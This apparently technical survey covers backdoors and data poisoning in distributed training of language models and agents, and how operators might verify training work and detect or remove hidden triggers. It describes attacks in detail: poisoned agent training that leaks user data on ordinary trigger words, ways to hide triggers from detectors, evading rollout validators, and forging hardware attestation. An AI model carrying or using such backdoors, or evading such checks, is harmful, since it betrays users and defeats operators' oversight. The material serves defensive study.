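With ordinary software, third parties can build a program from its public source code and compare the result with the published file. If the build is reproducible, the two should be identical bit for bit. An independent build of Ultralytics would have differed from the published package, because the miner wasn't in the source code.

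Models are harder to reproduce, partly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In a distributed run, the order can depend on whose update arrives first, so an honest repetition may produce slightly different weights. An operator could fix the order and record everything, but somebody would still have to pay to repeat the training.

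Semgrep and flyingpenguin disagree about how much rebuilding could achieve. Semgrep compares models to a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run. Thompson's compiler secretly added a backdoor to programs it produced, including new versions of itself, so reading the source code would never reveal it. A model might likewise inherit hidden behavior from an earlier model used to make it.

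flyingpenguin replies that programmers have an answer to Thompson. David Wheeler showed that a second, independently made compiler can be used to rebuild the suspicious one, and a difference in the results exposes the hidden code. For a model, the equivalent would be retraining from data with a verified origin, which outsiders can do only if both the weights and the data are public.

Repeating the training and comparing the results would expose someone who had altered the weights afterward, but it wouldn't help against poisoned data. Anyone who trained on the same contaminated dataset would get the same backdoor and take the match as evidence that the model was clean. Wheeler's method works because the second compiler has a separate history, so applying it to a model would require a second dataset with a separate history. But two models trained on different data would differ in millions of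 harmless ways, so comparing them would not be enough to find a backdoor.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Clean records don't guarantee a clean model, so an operator may want to examine the weights directly. Microsoft (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight language models that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and checks how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output less random. Partial or approximate versions of a trigger often work too, which makes the trigger easier to find.

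Microsoft's scanner for backdoors in language models can be used without knowing the backdoor in advance, but it requires the model's files. It works best on backdoors that produce a predictable output and may miss more complex ones, according to Xakep's *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026). A backdoor that outputs gibberish or a fixed sentence would therefore be easier to find than one that makes the model tend to write insecure code, which looks different in every program.

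Another approach is to examine a model's activations while it runs. flyingpenguin cites probes from Anthropic that, given one case with a backdoor active and one without, would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. But Anthropic had built the backdoored models itself, and an outside attacker's backdoor might not leave the same signs.

Someone who recognises a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. Harabor and colleagues used the questions behind Anthropic's probes to find a direction in the activations of 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried to switch the backdoors off by pushing the activations along that direction, but this worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction based on the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspected a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

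flyingpenguin is right that open weights make these tests possible, while the customers of a closed model can't run them at all. Semgrep's broader point still stands, because no existing test can show that a model has no backdoor. An operator who finds nothing has ruled out some simple backdoors.

### Updates to devices

The robot company ends its run by sending the new model to its robots. They install any update signed with the company's key, so anyone who can use that key controls the whole fleet. The company can keep the key on a separate machine and require two people to approve each release. Robots should also refuse versions older than the one they have, because an attacker could otherwise send an old update that has a known flaw and a valid signature.

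Firmware, the low-level software inside a device's chips, needs the same protection. It starts before the operating system and can give it false information, so a malicious version could survive even if the company wiped the robot and reinstalled its software. With secure boot, fixed code in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on until the operating system starts. This stops unsigned firmware but not a malicious version that the manufacturer has signed. A server can also use attestation, which the next section explains, to request proof of what a device is running.

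Staged updates limit the damage when a bad version has a valid signature. The company might send the update to 50 robots, wait a week, then send it to 500 and finally to all 5,000. If a fault affects one robot in 20 during the first week, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the first 50 will show it. A backdoor is much harder to catch this way. If only one robot in 10,000 encounters its trigger in a week, the chance that any of the first 50 will is about 0.5%.

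Federated learning makes staging harder because the server sends out new weights in every round, and robots that train on old ones produce outdated updates. The company can avoid this problem by keeping two models on each robot. One receives each round's weights and is used only for training, while the other controls the robot and changes only after the company has tested a new version. This takes more storage, and the tests could still miss a backdoor, but a bad round of training wouldn't immediately change how 5,000 robots behave.

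## Checking that a remote machine did the work assigned to it

A hash can show that a participant started from the right files, but not what its machine did with them afterwards. An operator needs verification to show that the machine ran the agreed computation on the stated input. Verification doesn't show that the input was clean or that the result is harmless.

Even a perfect check of a machine's computation can accept a harmful update and reject a useful one. It would accept an update from a hospital's machine that trained exactly as instructed on records that include forged referrals. It would reject an update from a volunteer who trained on twice as much text as the rules require, even if that update improved the model more than anyone else's. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, therefore prefer to score how useful a contribution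 is.

Recomputation, TOPLOC and attestation check whether a machine did the assigned computation, while loss scoring checks whether its result is useful. SENTINEL only checks whether a machine's output looks normal, so it doesn't verify that the machine did the assigned work.

### Repeating the work

The most direct check is to have another machine repeat the work and compare the results. But an operator with enough trusted machines to repeat everything wouldn't need outside participants. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), written mostly by people at Gensyn, the company behind SAPO, instead gives the same job to two or more untrusted participants. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong.

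Two runs that start from the same weights and end with different ones must diverge at some step. Suppose a job has 8,000 steps, and each participant saves a checkpoint every 400 steps and sends its hash to the referee. If the first seven hashes match and the eighth doesn't, the runs diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,200. Both participants repeat those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps, then repeat the 20 steps where the hashes first differ and send a hash after each one. The referee can then identify the exact step where the runs diverged, and each participant has repeated only about 5% of the job.

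A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. The participants send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where they disagree. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee performs that operation itself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

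Verde's referee will accept the correct result if at least one participant is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. The referee will accept a wrong result if all of them are dishonest. When an attacker runs 30% of the machines and the operator picks two at random, both will belong to the attacker about 9% of the time. With three machines, the chance that all belong to the attacker falls to about 3%. A Sybil attack raises these figures, so Verde still depends on some limit on how many identities an attacker can create.

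### Why identical programs give different bits

Verde compares hashes, so it works only if honest participants get exactly the same result. Rounding makes that result depend on the order of additions, and different graphics chips may divide a long sum among their cores differently. Two honest participants could therefore finish with slightly different weights, and the referee would wrongly accuse one of them.

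RepOps, a software library by Arun and colleagues, removes the difference by fixing the order of additions wherever that order affects the result. In a matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. RepOps makes the chip add the products within each sum in a fixed order, but the chip can still compute different sums at the same time because they don't affect one another.

This checking method slows training because it makes less use of the chip's cores. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer to train on an A100 data-centre chip and 374% longer on a smaller T4. Since two participants do the work, the total chip time is about 3.3 times that of ordinary training on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4.

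Cryptographic proofs don't require a second participant, because a machine can prove mathematically that it ran a program correctly. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Proving one training step takes about 15 minutes for a network of only 125 million parameters.

Recomputation detects any departure from the agreed program, including skipped steps and updates that an attacker wrote directly. In principle, it would also expose the pipeline backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted. But RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single chip per participant, while developers commonly train large models with 16-bit numbers on many chips. An operator could accept results that approximately match, but Baruch and colleagues' attack showed that small biases can do considerable damage.

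Recomputation is a poor fit for federated learning, because the second participant and the referee would both need the private data. Phones would also have difficulty doing all the work twice and storing the checkpoints, which take up hundreds of gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. A phone might be able to serve as the referee, since the largest operation can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

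### Checking rollouts with TOPLOC

INTELLECT-2's validators checked rollouts with TOPLOC, a method that requires less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes how a worker commits to its computation while it writes an answer. After every 32 tokens, the worker takes the activations from the model's last layer, finds the 128 largest values and encodes their sizes and positions in a 258-byte record. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so honest workers with different chips produce similar records.

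The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks that the activations match the worker's record closely enough. This is much faster than generating the text, because a chip can check all the tokens in one pass instead of producing them one at a time. Jaghouar and colleagues claim that checking is up to 100 times faster, and say that producing the records slowed workers by about 1%.

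In tests on different chips and software, honest records differed clearly from the validator's in at most 28 of 128 values. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 values, and using a different model changed at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning or small changes to the prompt are harder to detect.

A matching record shows that the worker ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A worker could write answers with a small model and then run the large one over them once to produce valid records. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token. When the large model writes the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1, but text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0.

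Other checks dealt with simpler ways to cheat:

- Stopping early saves computing, so an answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker that the model considered at least 10% likely.
- The formula that assigned problems by machine address also kept workers from choosing easy ones.
- Rewards had to fall within set limits. This would catch a reward of 1,000 but not a reward of 1 for a wrong answer, so the trainer would still need to recompute rewards.

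A patient attacker could probably get past these checks. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, false arithmetic made up of plausible tokens passed a similar test. A worker could also generate several answers with the right model and submit whichever suited the attack. TOPLOC also would not detect tool outputs falsified by an agent's worker, because they count as part of the stated input.

Ong and colleagues note that someone might search for prompts that make rounding errors grow until an honest worker's record fails the check. In a run that, like INTELLECT-2, evicts workers for failed checks, an attacker who could submit such prompts might get honest machines removed.

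TOPLOC requires everyone to trust the validator, which needs enough memory to run the model. It suits weak devices better than recomputation does, because a device that can already run the model has to add only a small record. But Ong and colleagues tested it on graphics cards, not phones, and it checks only text generation, so a training run in which participants send weight updates needs a different method.

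### Scoring updates by their effect on loss

For Covenant-72B, the validator used a system called Gauntlet, which measures whether each update improves the model. If $\theta$ is the current weights and $L(\theta, D)$ is the loss on a small batch of text $D$, the score of participant $p$ is

$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\,\Delta_p,\ D)$$

Here $\Delta_p$ is the participant's weights before training minus its weights after training, so subtracting $\Delta_p$ applies the update. The factor $\beta$ sets the size of the trial step. If the loss is 2.500 before the step and 2.498 after it, the score is 0.002.

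Scores this small vary a lot from round to round, and in an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validators could compare only five participants per round. Lidin and colleagues therefore ranked the participants within each comparison and kept a long-term rating for each, like a chess rating.

Anyone could download the other participants' updates, so a participant might skip the training and submit a copy. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant different data and compares how much the participant's update lowers the loss on that data and on other data. An update from honest training should usually help more with the assigned data, but a copied update has no such advantage, so the copier's score stays close to zero or becomes negative.

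In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the validator used 16.9 of them. It rescaled the updates relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate the average by sending a very large one. Lidin and colleagues capped contributors at 20 per round and kept a few extra participants active to replace any that dropped out.

Loss scoring adds almost no work for participants, and the validator only has to run small batches through the model without training it. The method detects useless, copied and plainly harmful updates. Like other tests that don't include a backdoor's trigger, it usually misses the backdoor, so a participant could train properly on its assigned data, add a backdoor and still get a good score. With about 17 contributors per round, that participant's update would make up about 6% of the average.

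Gauntlet's developers acknowledge that it may miss malicious behavior, and that a participant can send one bad update before its score falls. Everyone also has to trust the validators. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, several validators put up deposits and the blockchain combined their scores, but the one with the largest deposit supplied the list of contributors and the location of the checkpoints. An attacker who put up the largest deposit would have controlled both.

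The method suits a few powerful participants training on public data. It can't be used with secure aggregation, because the validator has to see each update to score it, and the test for copying requires the validator to have the participants' data. One phone's update, based on a few hundred examples, might change the loss by less than the random variation between batches. As with robust aggregation, a children's hospital's update might look useless if the validator tested it only on adult patients' records.

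### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which code it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from other software, including the operating system. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer has certified. An operator can check that the hash matches the approved training program before sending any data or weights.

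Training also needs graphics chips, and some now offer similar protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines a signed report from the processor with one from the Nvidia chip and encrypts the connection between them. If it works, it stops even the machine's owner from reading the weights or training data, which none of the other methods can do.

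The operator can check a report quickly, without repeating any of the work. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) measured about 14 milliseconds for an ordinary check on one Intel system. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, stresses that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A participant could also run the approved program on poisoned data and still pass the check.

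Users of the technology must also trust the manufacturer, and trust whoever holds the machine not to attack the hardware. A company that rents servers has to trust only the cloud provider not to do this, but in a permissionless run the participant holds the machine and may be the attacker.

Researchers showed in 2025 that such physical attacks had become cheap. In one, called TEE.fail, the attacker puts a small device between a memory module and the motherboard and watches the encrypted data pass. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so the attacker can learn to recognise patterns and work out secret keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment built for under $1,000, while earlier research had put a similar setup at about $170,000. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must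 also control the operating system, but a machine's owner already does.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. With the key, they could sign reports for programs that ran without any protection. They also passed off an Nvidia report from another computer as coming from their own machine. A participant who did this could run any code while appearing to run the approved training program.

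Another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, uses a device that makes the processor use the wrong memory location. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the device costs less than 50 euros. According to SecurityWeek, the attack works only with older DDR4 memory, but an attacker needs only brief access to the machine, or could tamper with memory modules before delivery. Intel confirms that Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, can expose the keys used by one of its attestation systems.

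Manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope for these products, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to properties of large generative models, also excludes physical attacks.

Keeping machines in a guarded building doesn't stop a malicious host from attacking them with software alone. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, a 2026 attack of this kind, lets a cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. It worked every time in the researchers' tests.

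Sakurai proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they guard. A hospital group, for example, would sign a certificate for the unique identifier in each of its processors, and the training server would accept only machines with such a certificate. This adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere wouldn't help an attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to a processor that the group hasn't approved. The method is useful for a company or a federation, but not for a volunteer with a server at home, who has no organisation to vouch for the machine.

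The protections described here are features of server processors, so an operator can't use them on phones or small robots. Many phones have their own secure hardware, which the 2025 attacks didn't test. Even if such hardware works as intended, it can't detect that someone has put misleading objects in front of a robot's camera.

### Random audits with a deposit

An operator can save money by checking only some of the work, chosen at random, and taking a deposit from anyone who fails. Suppose cheating on a task saves a participant 1 unit of computing cost, the deposit is 20 units, and the operator audits 5% of tasks. If every audit of a false result succeeds, the participant keeps the saving 95% of the time and loses the deposit 5% of the time:

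$$\text{expected gain} = 0.95 \times 1 = 0.95 \qquad \text{expected loss} = 0.05 \times 20 = 1.0$$

Cheating loses 0.05 units on average, so a participant who only wants money will do the work. But if audits caught only 90% of the false results they examined, the expected gain from cheating would rise to 0.955 and the expected loss would fall to 0.9, making cheating profitable. A larger deposit would fix this, but would also keep out honest volunteers who couldn't afford it.

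The calculation is different for an attacker who is willing to pay to do damage. Suppose the attacker needs 20 poisoned contributions to get through and registers a new identity each time it is caught. On average, it will lose about one deposit, or 21 units in total. If a unit is the cost of generating one batch of rollouts, that could be a small price for a backdoor in a widely used agent. This estimate also assumes that the audits detect the poison, but a correct computation on poisoned data would pass.

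In INTELLECT-2, validators checked randomly chosen answers without workers knowing in advance which ones, and a rejected file led to a penalty and eviction. This deters lazy workers, but the trainer may still use poisoned answers that nobody checked. To stop saboteurs, an operator has to check every contribution before using it. At TOPLOC's best claimed speed, checking every answer would take about 1% as much time as generating them, so random sampling saves little time. Checking everything by recomputation at least doubles the computation required.

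Audits add little work for a weak device, but deposits are impractical for phones, since few owners would risk money to let their phone train a model overnight. The maker could exclude a phone that failed an audit, though the attacker could buy another.

### Which attacks each method catches

The table assumes that the operator checks every contribution and that the trusted hardware is intact. The TOPLOC column includes INTELLECT-2's other checks.

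| Attack | Recomputation | TOPLOC | Loss scoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping work or using a cheaper model | Yes | Usually | If the update is less useful | Yes |
| Copying another participant's update | Yes | Doesn't apply | Usually | Yes |
| Writing a backdoor directly into an update | Yes | Doesn't apply | Rarely | Yes |
| Planting text in a rollout | Yes, if the model's random choices are fixed in advance | Only if the text is improbable | Doesn't apply | Yes |
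| Falsifying tool results or sensor data | No | No | Only if the update raises the loss | Only if the tool runs inside the protected environment |
| Poisoning data that participants have agreed to use | No | No | Rarely | No |
| What defeats the check itself | Controlling every copy of the job, or the referee | Controlling the validator | Controlling the validators | Physical access to the machine, or a flaw in the processor |

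## What changes when the tampered model acts as an agent

The harm a backdoor does depends on what people let the finished model do. A user may notice a backdoored chat model's wrong answer before acting on it, but a backdoored agent can make a payment, delete files or send an email itself, often before anyone reads its output. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) use judgement rather than measurement to rate the security risk at five levels of autonomy, from minimal for a system that returns single answers to very high for one that plans and acts continuously.

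Permissions matter at least as much as autonomy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions for stealing data through a backdoored agent: the agent has access to a secret, the trigger arrives, the agent has the authority to act, there is a route out of the system, and the attacker can receive what comes out. Theft fails if any one of these is missing. For example, a backdoored model on a computer with no network connection can't send anything. Training attacks therefore matter more when the model runs an agent with useful permissions, but hardly more when the agent only drafts text for a person to check.

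### Triggers in pages, files and tool results

A chat model mostly reads what its user types, but an agent also reads web pages, files and tool results. Any of these can contain a trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to be the user or know who the user is.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on several agent tasks, including simulated online shopping. In one experiment, a user's request for sneakers triggered the backdoor, and the agent searched only for Adidas. In another, the agent searched normally but bought Adidas whenever the brand appeared in the results. With 50 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked in 100% of tests when the trigger was in the request and 78% when it was in the search results. With ten examples, the rates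 were 51% and 48%.

An operator who only counted completed tasks would have missed the backdoor in the user's request. The backdoored agent completed 94% of the sneaker purchases, compared with 84% for an agent trained on honest examples of the same requests. But its average reward, which reflects how well the purchase suited the request, was 48.3, compared with 61.8 for the other agent.

Yang and colleagues also trained an agent to prefer a particular translation tool. The tool's owner could then read every text the agent sent to it. The translations could still be correct, so testing the final answers would not reveal the problem.

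More recent experiments used stronger models and more harmful actions. Besides the poisoned environments described in an earlier section, Boisvert and colleagues tested poisoned records placed directly in the training data of a customer-service agent. With 40 poisoned records among about 4,000 clean ones, the agent never leaked private data. With 80 it leaked in 1% of tests, and with 100 it leaked in 97%. With 200 poisoned records, a 3-billion-parameter model leaked in 47% of tests, while models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked in more than 99%.

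The attacker's goal affects how soon an operator notices. Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to open the attacker's site rather than leak data. The agent opened the site in 69% of tests but completed only 5% of its tasks. Leaking data is harder to notice because it adds one step and leaves the rest of the task intact.

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built backdoors triggered by ordinary words, such as "donepezil", a dementia drug, or "OBS" and "Twitch" together in a question about livestreaming. Once triggered, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, sends this to the attacker inside a request that resembles a documentation search, and answers the user's question. The attacker's server can include the trigger words in its reply, which keeps the backdoor active in later turns even if the user doesn't repeat them. The attack requires an agent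 that stores information about the user and can contact any outside server, so a strict list of approved sites would block most of it.

With robots, the trigger can also be a condition that builds up during a task. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) tested a trigger based on the robot's history, with language models controlling the robots. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B carried out the malicious command in all ten trials of every scenario, and the robots still completed most of their ordinary tasks when the trigger was absent. Ten trials is a small sample, but the experiment shows why testing single prompts isn't enough, because a tester would have to reproduce the right sequence of events out of an enormous number of possible ones.

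### Ten thousand agents with the same flaw

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each fails independently once in 1,000 days on average. About ten will fail on a typical day. A day with 25 or more failures should happen only about once in 60 years, so the company can plan its staff and backups around a small number.

Now suppose all the agents share a backdoor, and its trigger is on a news page that 3,000 of them read one morning. If the backdoor always works, all 3,000 fail together. At the 78% success rate that Yang and colleagues found for triggers in search results, about 2,340 fail. If such a page appeared once every 300 days and the backdoor always worked, the average would still be ten failures a day. A company that looked only at averages would therefore think the two fleets were equally reliable.

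Shared backdoors also defeat cross-checking. If three agents must approve each payment and each is wrong independently once in 1,000 payments, all three will be wrong on the same payment once in a billion. But three copies of the same backdoored model can all approve the same bad payment whenever it contains the trigger. Using models from different developers helps, unless the developers started from the same base model or trained on the same poisoned dataset.

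How much damage the agents do still depends on their permissions. Matsuoka compares an agent confined to a disposable workspace, which can destroy only files that the operator can restore, with a fleet whose members share memory, credentials and messaging. In such a fleet, one compromised agent can also affect others. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups of agents, one well connected and one more isolated. Before anyone removes it, a compromised agent in the connected group compromises an average of 0.75 connected agents and 0.40 isolated ones. A compromised agent in the isolated group compromises an average of 0.55 connected agents and 0.45 isolated ones.

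Within either group alone, the attack would die out, because each agent compromises fewer than one other. But 100 compromised connected agents would produce 75 connected and 40 isolated ones, or 115 in total, and those would produce about 126. If $a$ and $d$ are the rates within the groups (both below one) and $b$ and $c$ are the rates between them, the attack keeps growing when

$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

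Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.14. Reducing contact between the groups can therefore stop the spread even if the rates within them stay the same.

In July 2025, an attacker used a misconfigured access token to add an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources to an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. A syntax error kept the instruction from running, but the incident showed how one release can reach many agents. The malicious text was in the software around the model, not in its weights. In sources published up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no case of a dormant backdoor causing destruction across a whole fleet.

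### Logs that teach the next model

If developers train a new agent on records from an agent that had a backdoor, some of those records may show the old agent responding to the trigger. Keeping only records of successful tasks won't remove them, since an agent can leak data and still complete its task.

Boisvert and colleagues tested a stricter filter for web-browsing records. One model inferred the apparent goal of each record, another scored whether the record made sense, and the filter kept only records with high scores. More than 1,200 poisoned records still got through, out of about 54,000.

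A company might save 40,000 successful records to train its next model, with one in 200 containing both the trigger and the leak. That gives 200 poisoned records, twice as many as it took to make the customer-service agent leak in 97% of tests, although they would be spread through ten times as much data. The new model could learn the backdoor even if the company started from a clean base model. This is an inference, because Boisvert and colleagues tested only one step from teacher to student, and their teacher had no backdoor.

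Distributed training makes these records harder to inspect. In federated learning, the logs stay on the devices, so the developer can't search them after discovering a trigger. The developer could ask each device to search its own logs and delete the matches, but a compromised device could ignore the request.

### Cheaper ways to misuse an agent

An attacker who wants something from an agent today would usually do better not to tamper with its training. Prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent will read, requires only a web page or an email. In Boisvert and colleagues' web tests, it worked 41% of the time against agents whose training had not been poisoned. An attacker with stolen credentials may not need the agent at all.

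Attackers can also misuse an agent whose model has not been tampered with. In August 2025, malware in the Nx software packages searched victims' computers for installed coding agents and tried to start them with their permission checks switched off, to help find sensitive files. Matsuoka points out that checking where the model came from would not have prevented this.

However, a backdoor has two advantages for a patient attacker. It remains until somebody replaces or repairs the model, whereas an injected instruction normally disappears at the end of the session unless the agent stores it. It also needs no visibly malicious input. A filter can look for text that tells an agent to send files somewhere, but a trigger word such as "sneakers" looks harmless, and ordinary users can set off the backdoor without knowing it.

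To gain these advantages, the attacker has to get into the training, wait for the model's release and hope that later training doesn't weaken the backdoor. A common trigger reaches more users but also makes the backdoor more likely to be noticed. Prompt injection or a stolen password is a better way to steal one company's data quickly. Tampering with training makes more sense for an attacker who wants lasting access to many agents and can tolerate failure.

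An operator can limit the damage without knowing which attack to expect. A separate program that blocks large deletions or transfers to unapproved destinations works the same way whether the agent's request came from a backdoor, an injected instruction or a mistake. The program has to run outside the model's control, because a compromised model could ignore a rule that is only in its prompt.

### What detectors find in finished models

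Microsoft's scanner, which looks for training examples that a poisoned model has memorised, had few false alarms in tests on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption behind it with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper did not test the whole scanner, but the result suggests that a trigger based on a topic or tone is harder to find than a fixed phrase.

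An auditor may be able to find part of a backdoor's trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines the weights and often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first among at least 49,000 candidates. The paper also reports that an attacker who knows about the method can hide the trigger during training without weakening the backdoor.

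*ToxScreen* (2026) compared ways to find the trigger itself. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one, only other strings that made the model misbehave. Those strings could mislead an auditor about what the attacker had planted. Another approach tested a list of candidate strings and ranked them by how often each caused the bad behavior, and it found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the list must include the trigger, and the auditor needs some idea of what the bad behavior looks like.

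A detector can also check inputs while a model is running, but false alarms are a serious problem. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.3% of triggered inputs but wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, an operator would get about 500 false alarms for every real one. The detector works only on masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right like most language models.

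Agents' inputs vary so much that false alarms can make a detector useless. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and flags tasks that strongly involve the changes. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, because the examples used to set its baseline differed too much from the agents' real work. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with an older defence for text classifiers. When the trigger's position was unknown, the defence missed at least 95% of the attacks at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs.

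Even a perfect scan of the weights would miss a backdoor outside them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) puts one in the chat template, a file supplied with the model that arranges each conversation before the model reads it. An operator who pins the weights by their hash should therefore pin the template too. On a set of agent tasks, this attack worked only 19.2% of the time with the model Qwen3-8B, partly because the model often reached its token limit before making a tool call.

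### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Safety training often leaves a backdoor in place, because its examples don't contain the trigger. According to Microsoft, Anthropic planted backdoors in its own models, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. The pipeline backdoor described earlier still worked in more than 60% of cases after safety training.

Training on harmless agent tasks did no better in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. After they fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service tasks and every time in web tasks. But poisoned records had made up half of the customer service training data and a quarter of the web data, which made the backdoor very hard to remove. A backdoor planted with a few hundred records might fade sooner. Other experiments have found that clean training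 gradually weakens some backdoors, so an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't predict the result.

A backdoor is much easier to remove once someone has found its trigger. In the masked diffusion models, self-distillation (training a model on its own outputs) using the trigger cut the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 1%, and the models kept most of their ordinary ability.

It may also be possible to block a backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found activation patterns that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off these patterns didn't necessarily stop the model from changing language, but switching off certain others did. A language switch is harmless and easy to recognise, but a backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool may be harder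 to separate from the agent's normal work.

### Going back to a clean version

If an operator can't remove a backdoor, they can return to a checkpoint saved before it appeared. For example, if an attacker joined a 100-round training run in round 40, the operator can restore the weights from the end of round 39 and repeat the remaining 61 rounds without the attacker. Subtracting the attacker's updates wouldn't work, because honest participants calculated their later updates from weights that contained the backdoor.

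Rolling back to a clean checkpoint requires knowing when the attack began. A backdoor that an attacker built up slowly has no obvious starting point, and if it came with the base model, every checkpoint contains it. Keeping old checkpoints also takes a lot of storage, so a small project may have only recent ones.

Replacing the weights may not be enough to recover a tampered agent. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tested attacks on different parts of agents built on a GPT model. Triggers persisted in 78% of attacks on the agent's memory, 60% of attacks on its tools and 44% of attacks on its planning. Recovery therefore has to cover the agent's notes, startup instructions and extensions, as well as any credentials the attacker may have copied. The operator should also keep the old agent's logs out of the next training run.

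### Models that nobody can recall

If a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can replace it within hours. It can't do this with open weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. Others may also have fine-tuned the model, compressed it or combined it with another. Some of these versions may still contain the backdoor, and blocking the original file's hash would miss them because each has its own. The same would apply to a backdoor in Covenant-72B, whose weights are public.

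If the developer warns users by publishing the trigger, operators can search for it and filter it out, but any attacker, including someone who had nothing to do with the original attack, can also use it against copies of the model that nobody has replaced. Matsuoka compares a known trigger to a vulnerability shared by every system that runs the model.

Devices that are offline don't receive the warning or the replacement. If 200 of the 5,000 warehouse robots in the earlier example are offline on the day of the recall, they will keep using the backdoored model. Permission that expires unless the robot checks in would eventually stop them, but a robot that stops halfway through a job can also cause an accident. A safer design would let it finish the current movement and then wait for a person. The company would also need to sign the restored weights as a new release, because its robots should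 refuse anything marked as an older version.

### Responsibility without a single owner

When one company trains an agent and runs it for customers, the customers know whom to hold responsible. Hospitals that train a model together can agree beforehand who investigates an attack and who pays for the damage. In a permissionless run, the participant who planted the backdoor may be known only by a cryptographic key, and someone else may later trigger it.

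Several parties could still have prevented some of the harm. Whoever ran the validator chose its checks, whoever published the weights decided what to tell users about how the model was trained, and the company that built an agent on those weights chose its permissions, tests and backups. It makes sense to hold each of them responsible for what they controlled, although courts and legislators may divide the responsibility differently. The company that deployed the agent will usually be the easiest for a victim to find, and it could have limited the agent's permissions even if it had no way of finding the backdoor.

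Holding a participant responsible requires evidence of what it sent. An operator that keeps every signed update can trace a suspicious one to a key, and in a federation to an organisation. Secure aggregation prevents this, so hospitals that use it may never learn which of them introduced a backdoor. Tracing an update doesn't prove guilt either, since the participant may have trained honestly on forged records. A permissionless run can confiscate the participant's deposit, but few volunteers could afford one large enough to compensate victims.
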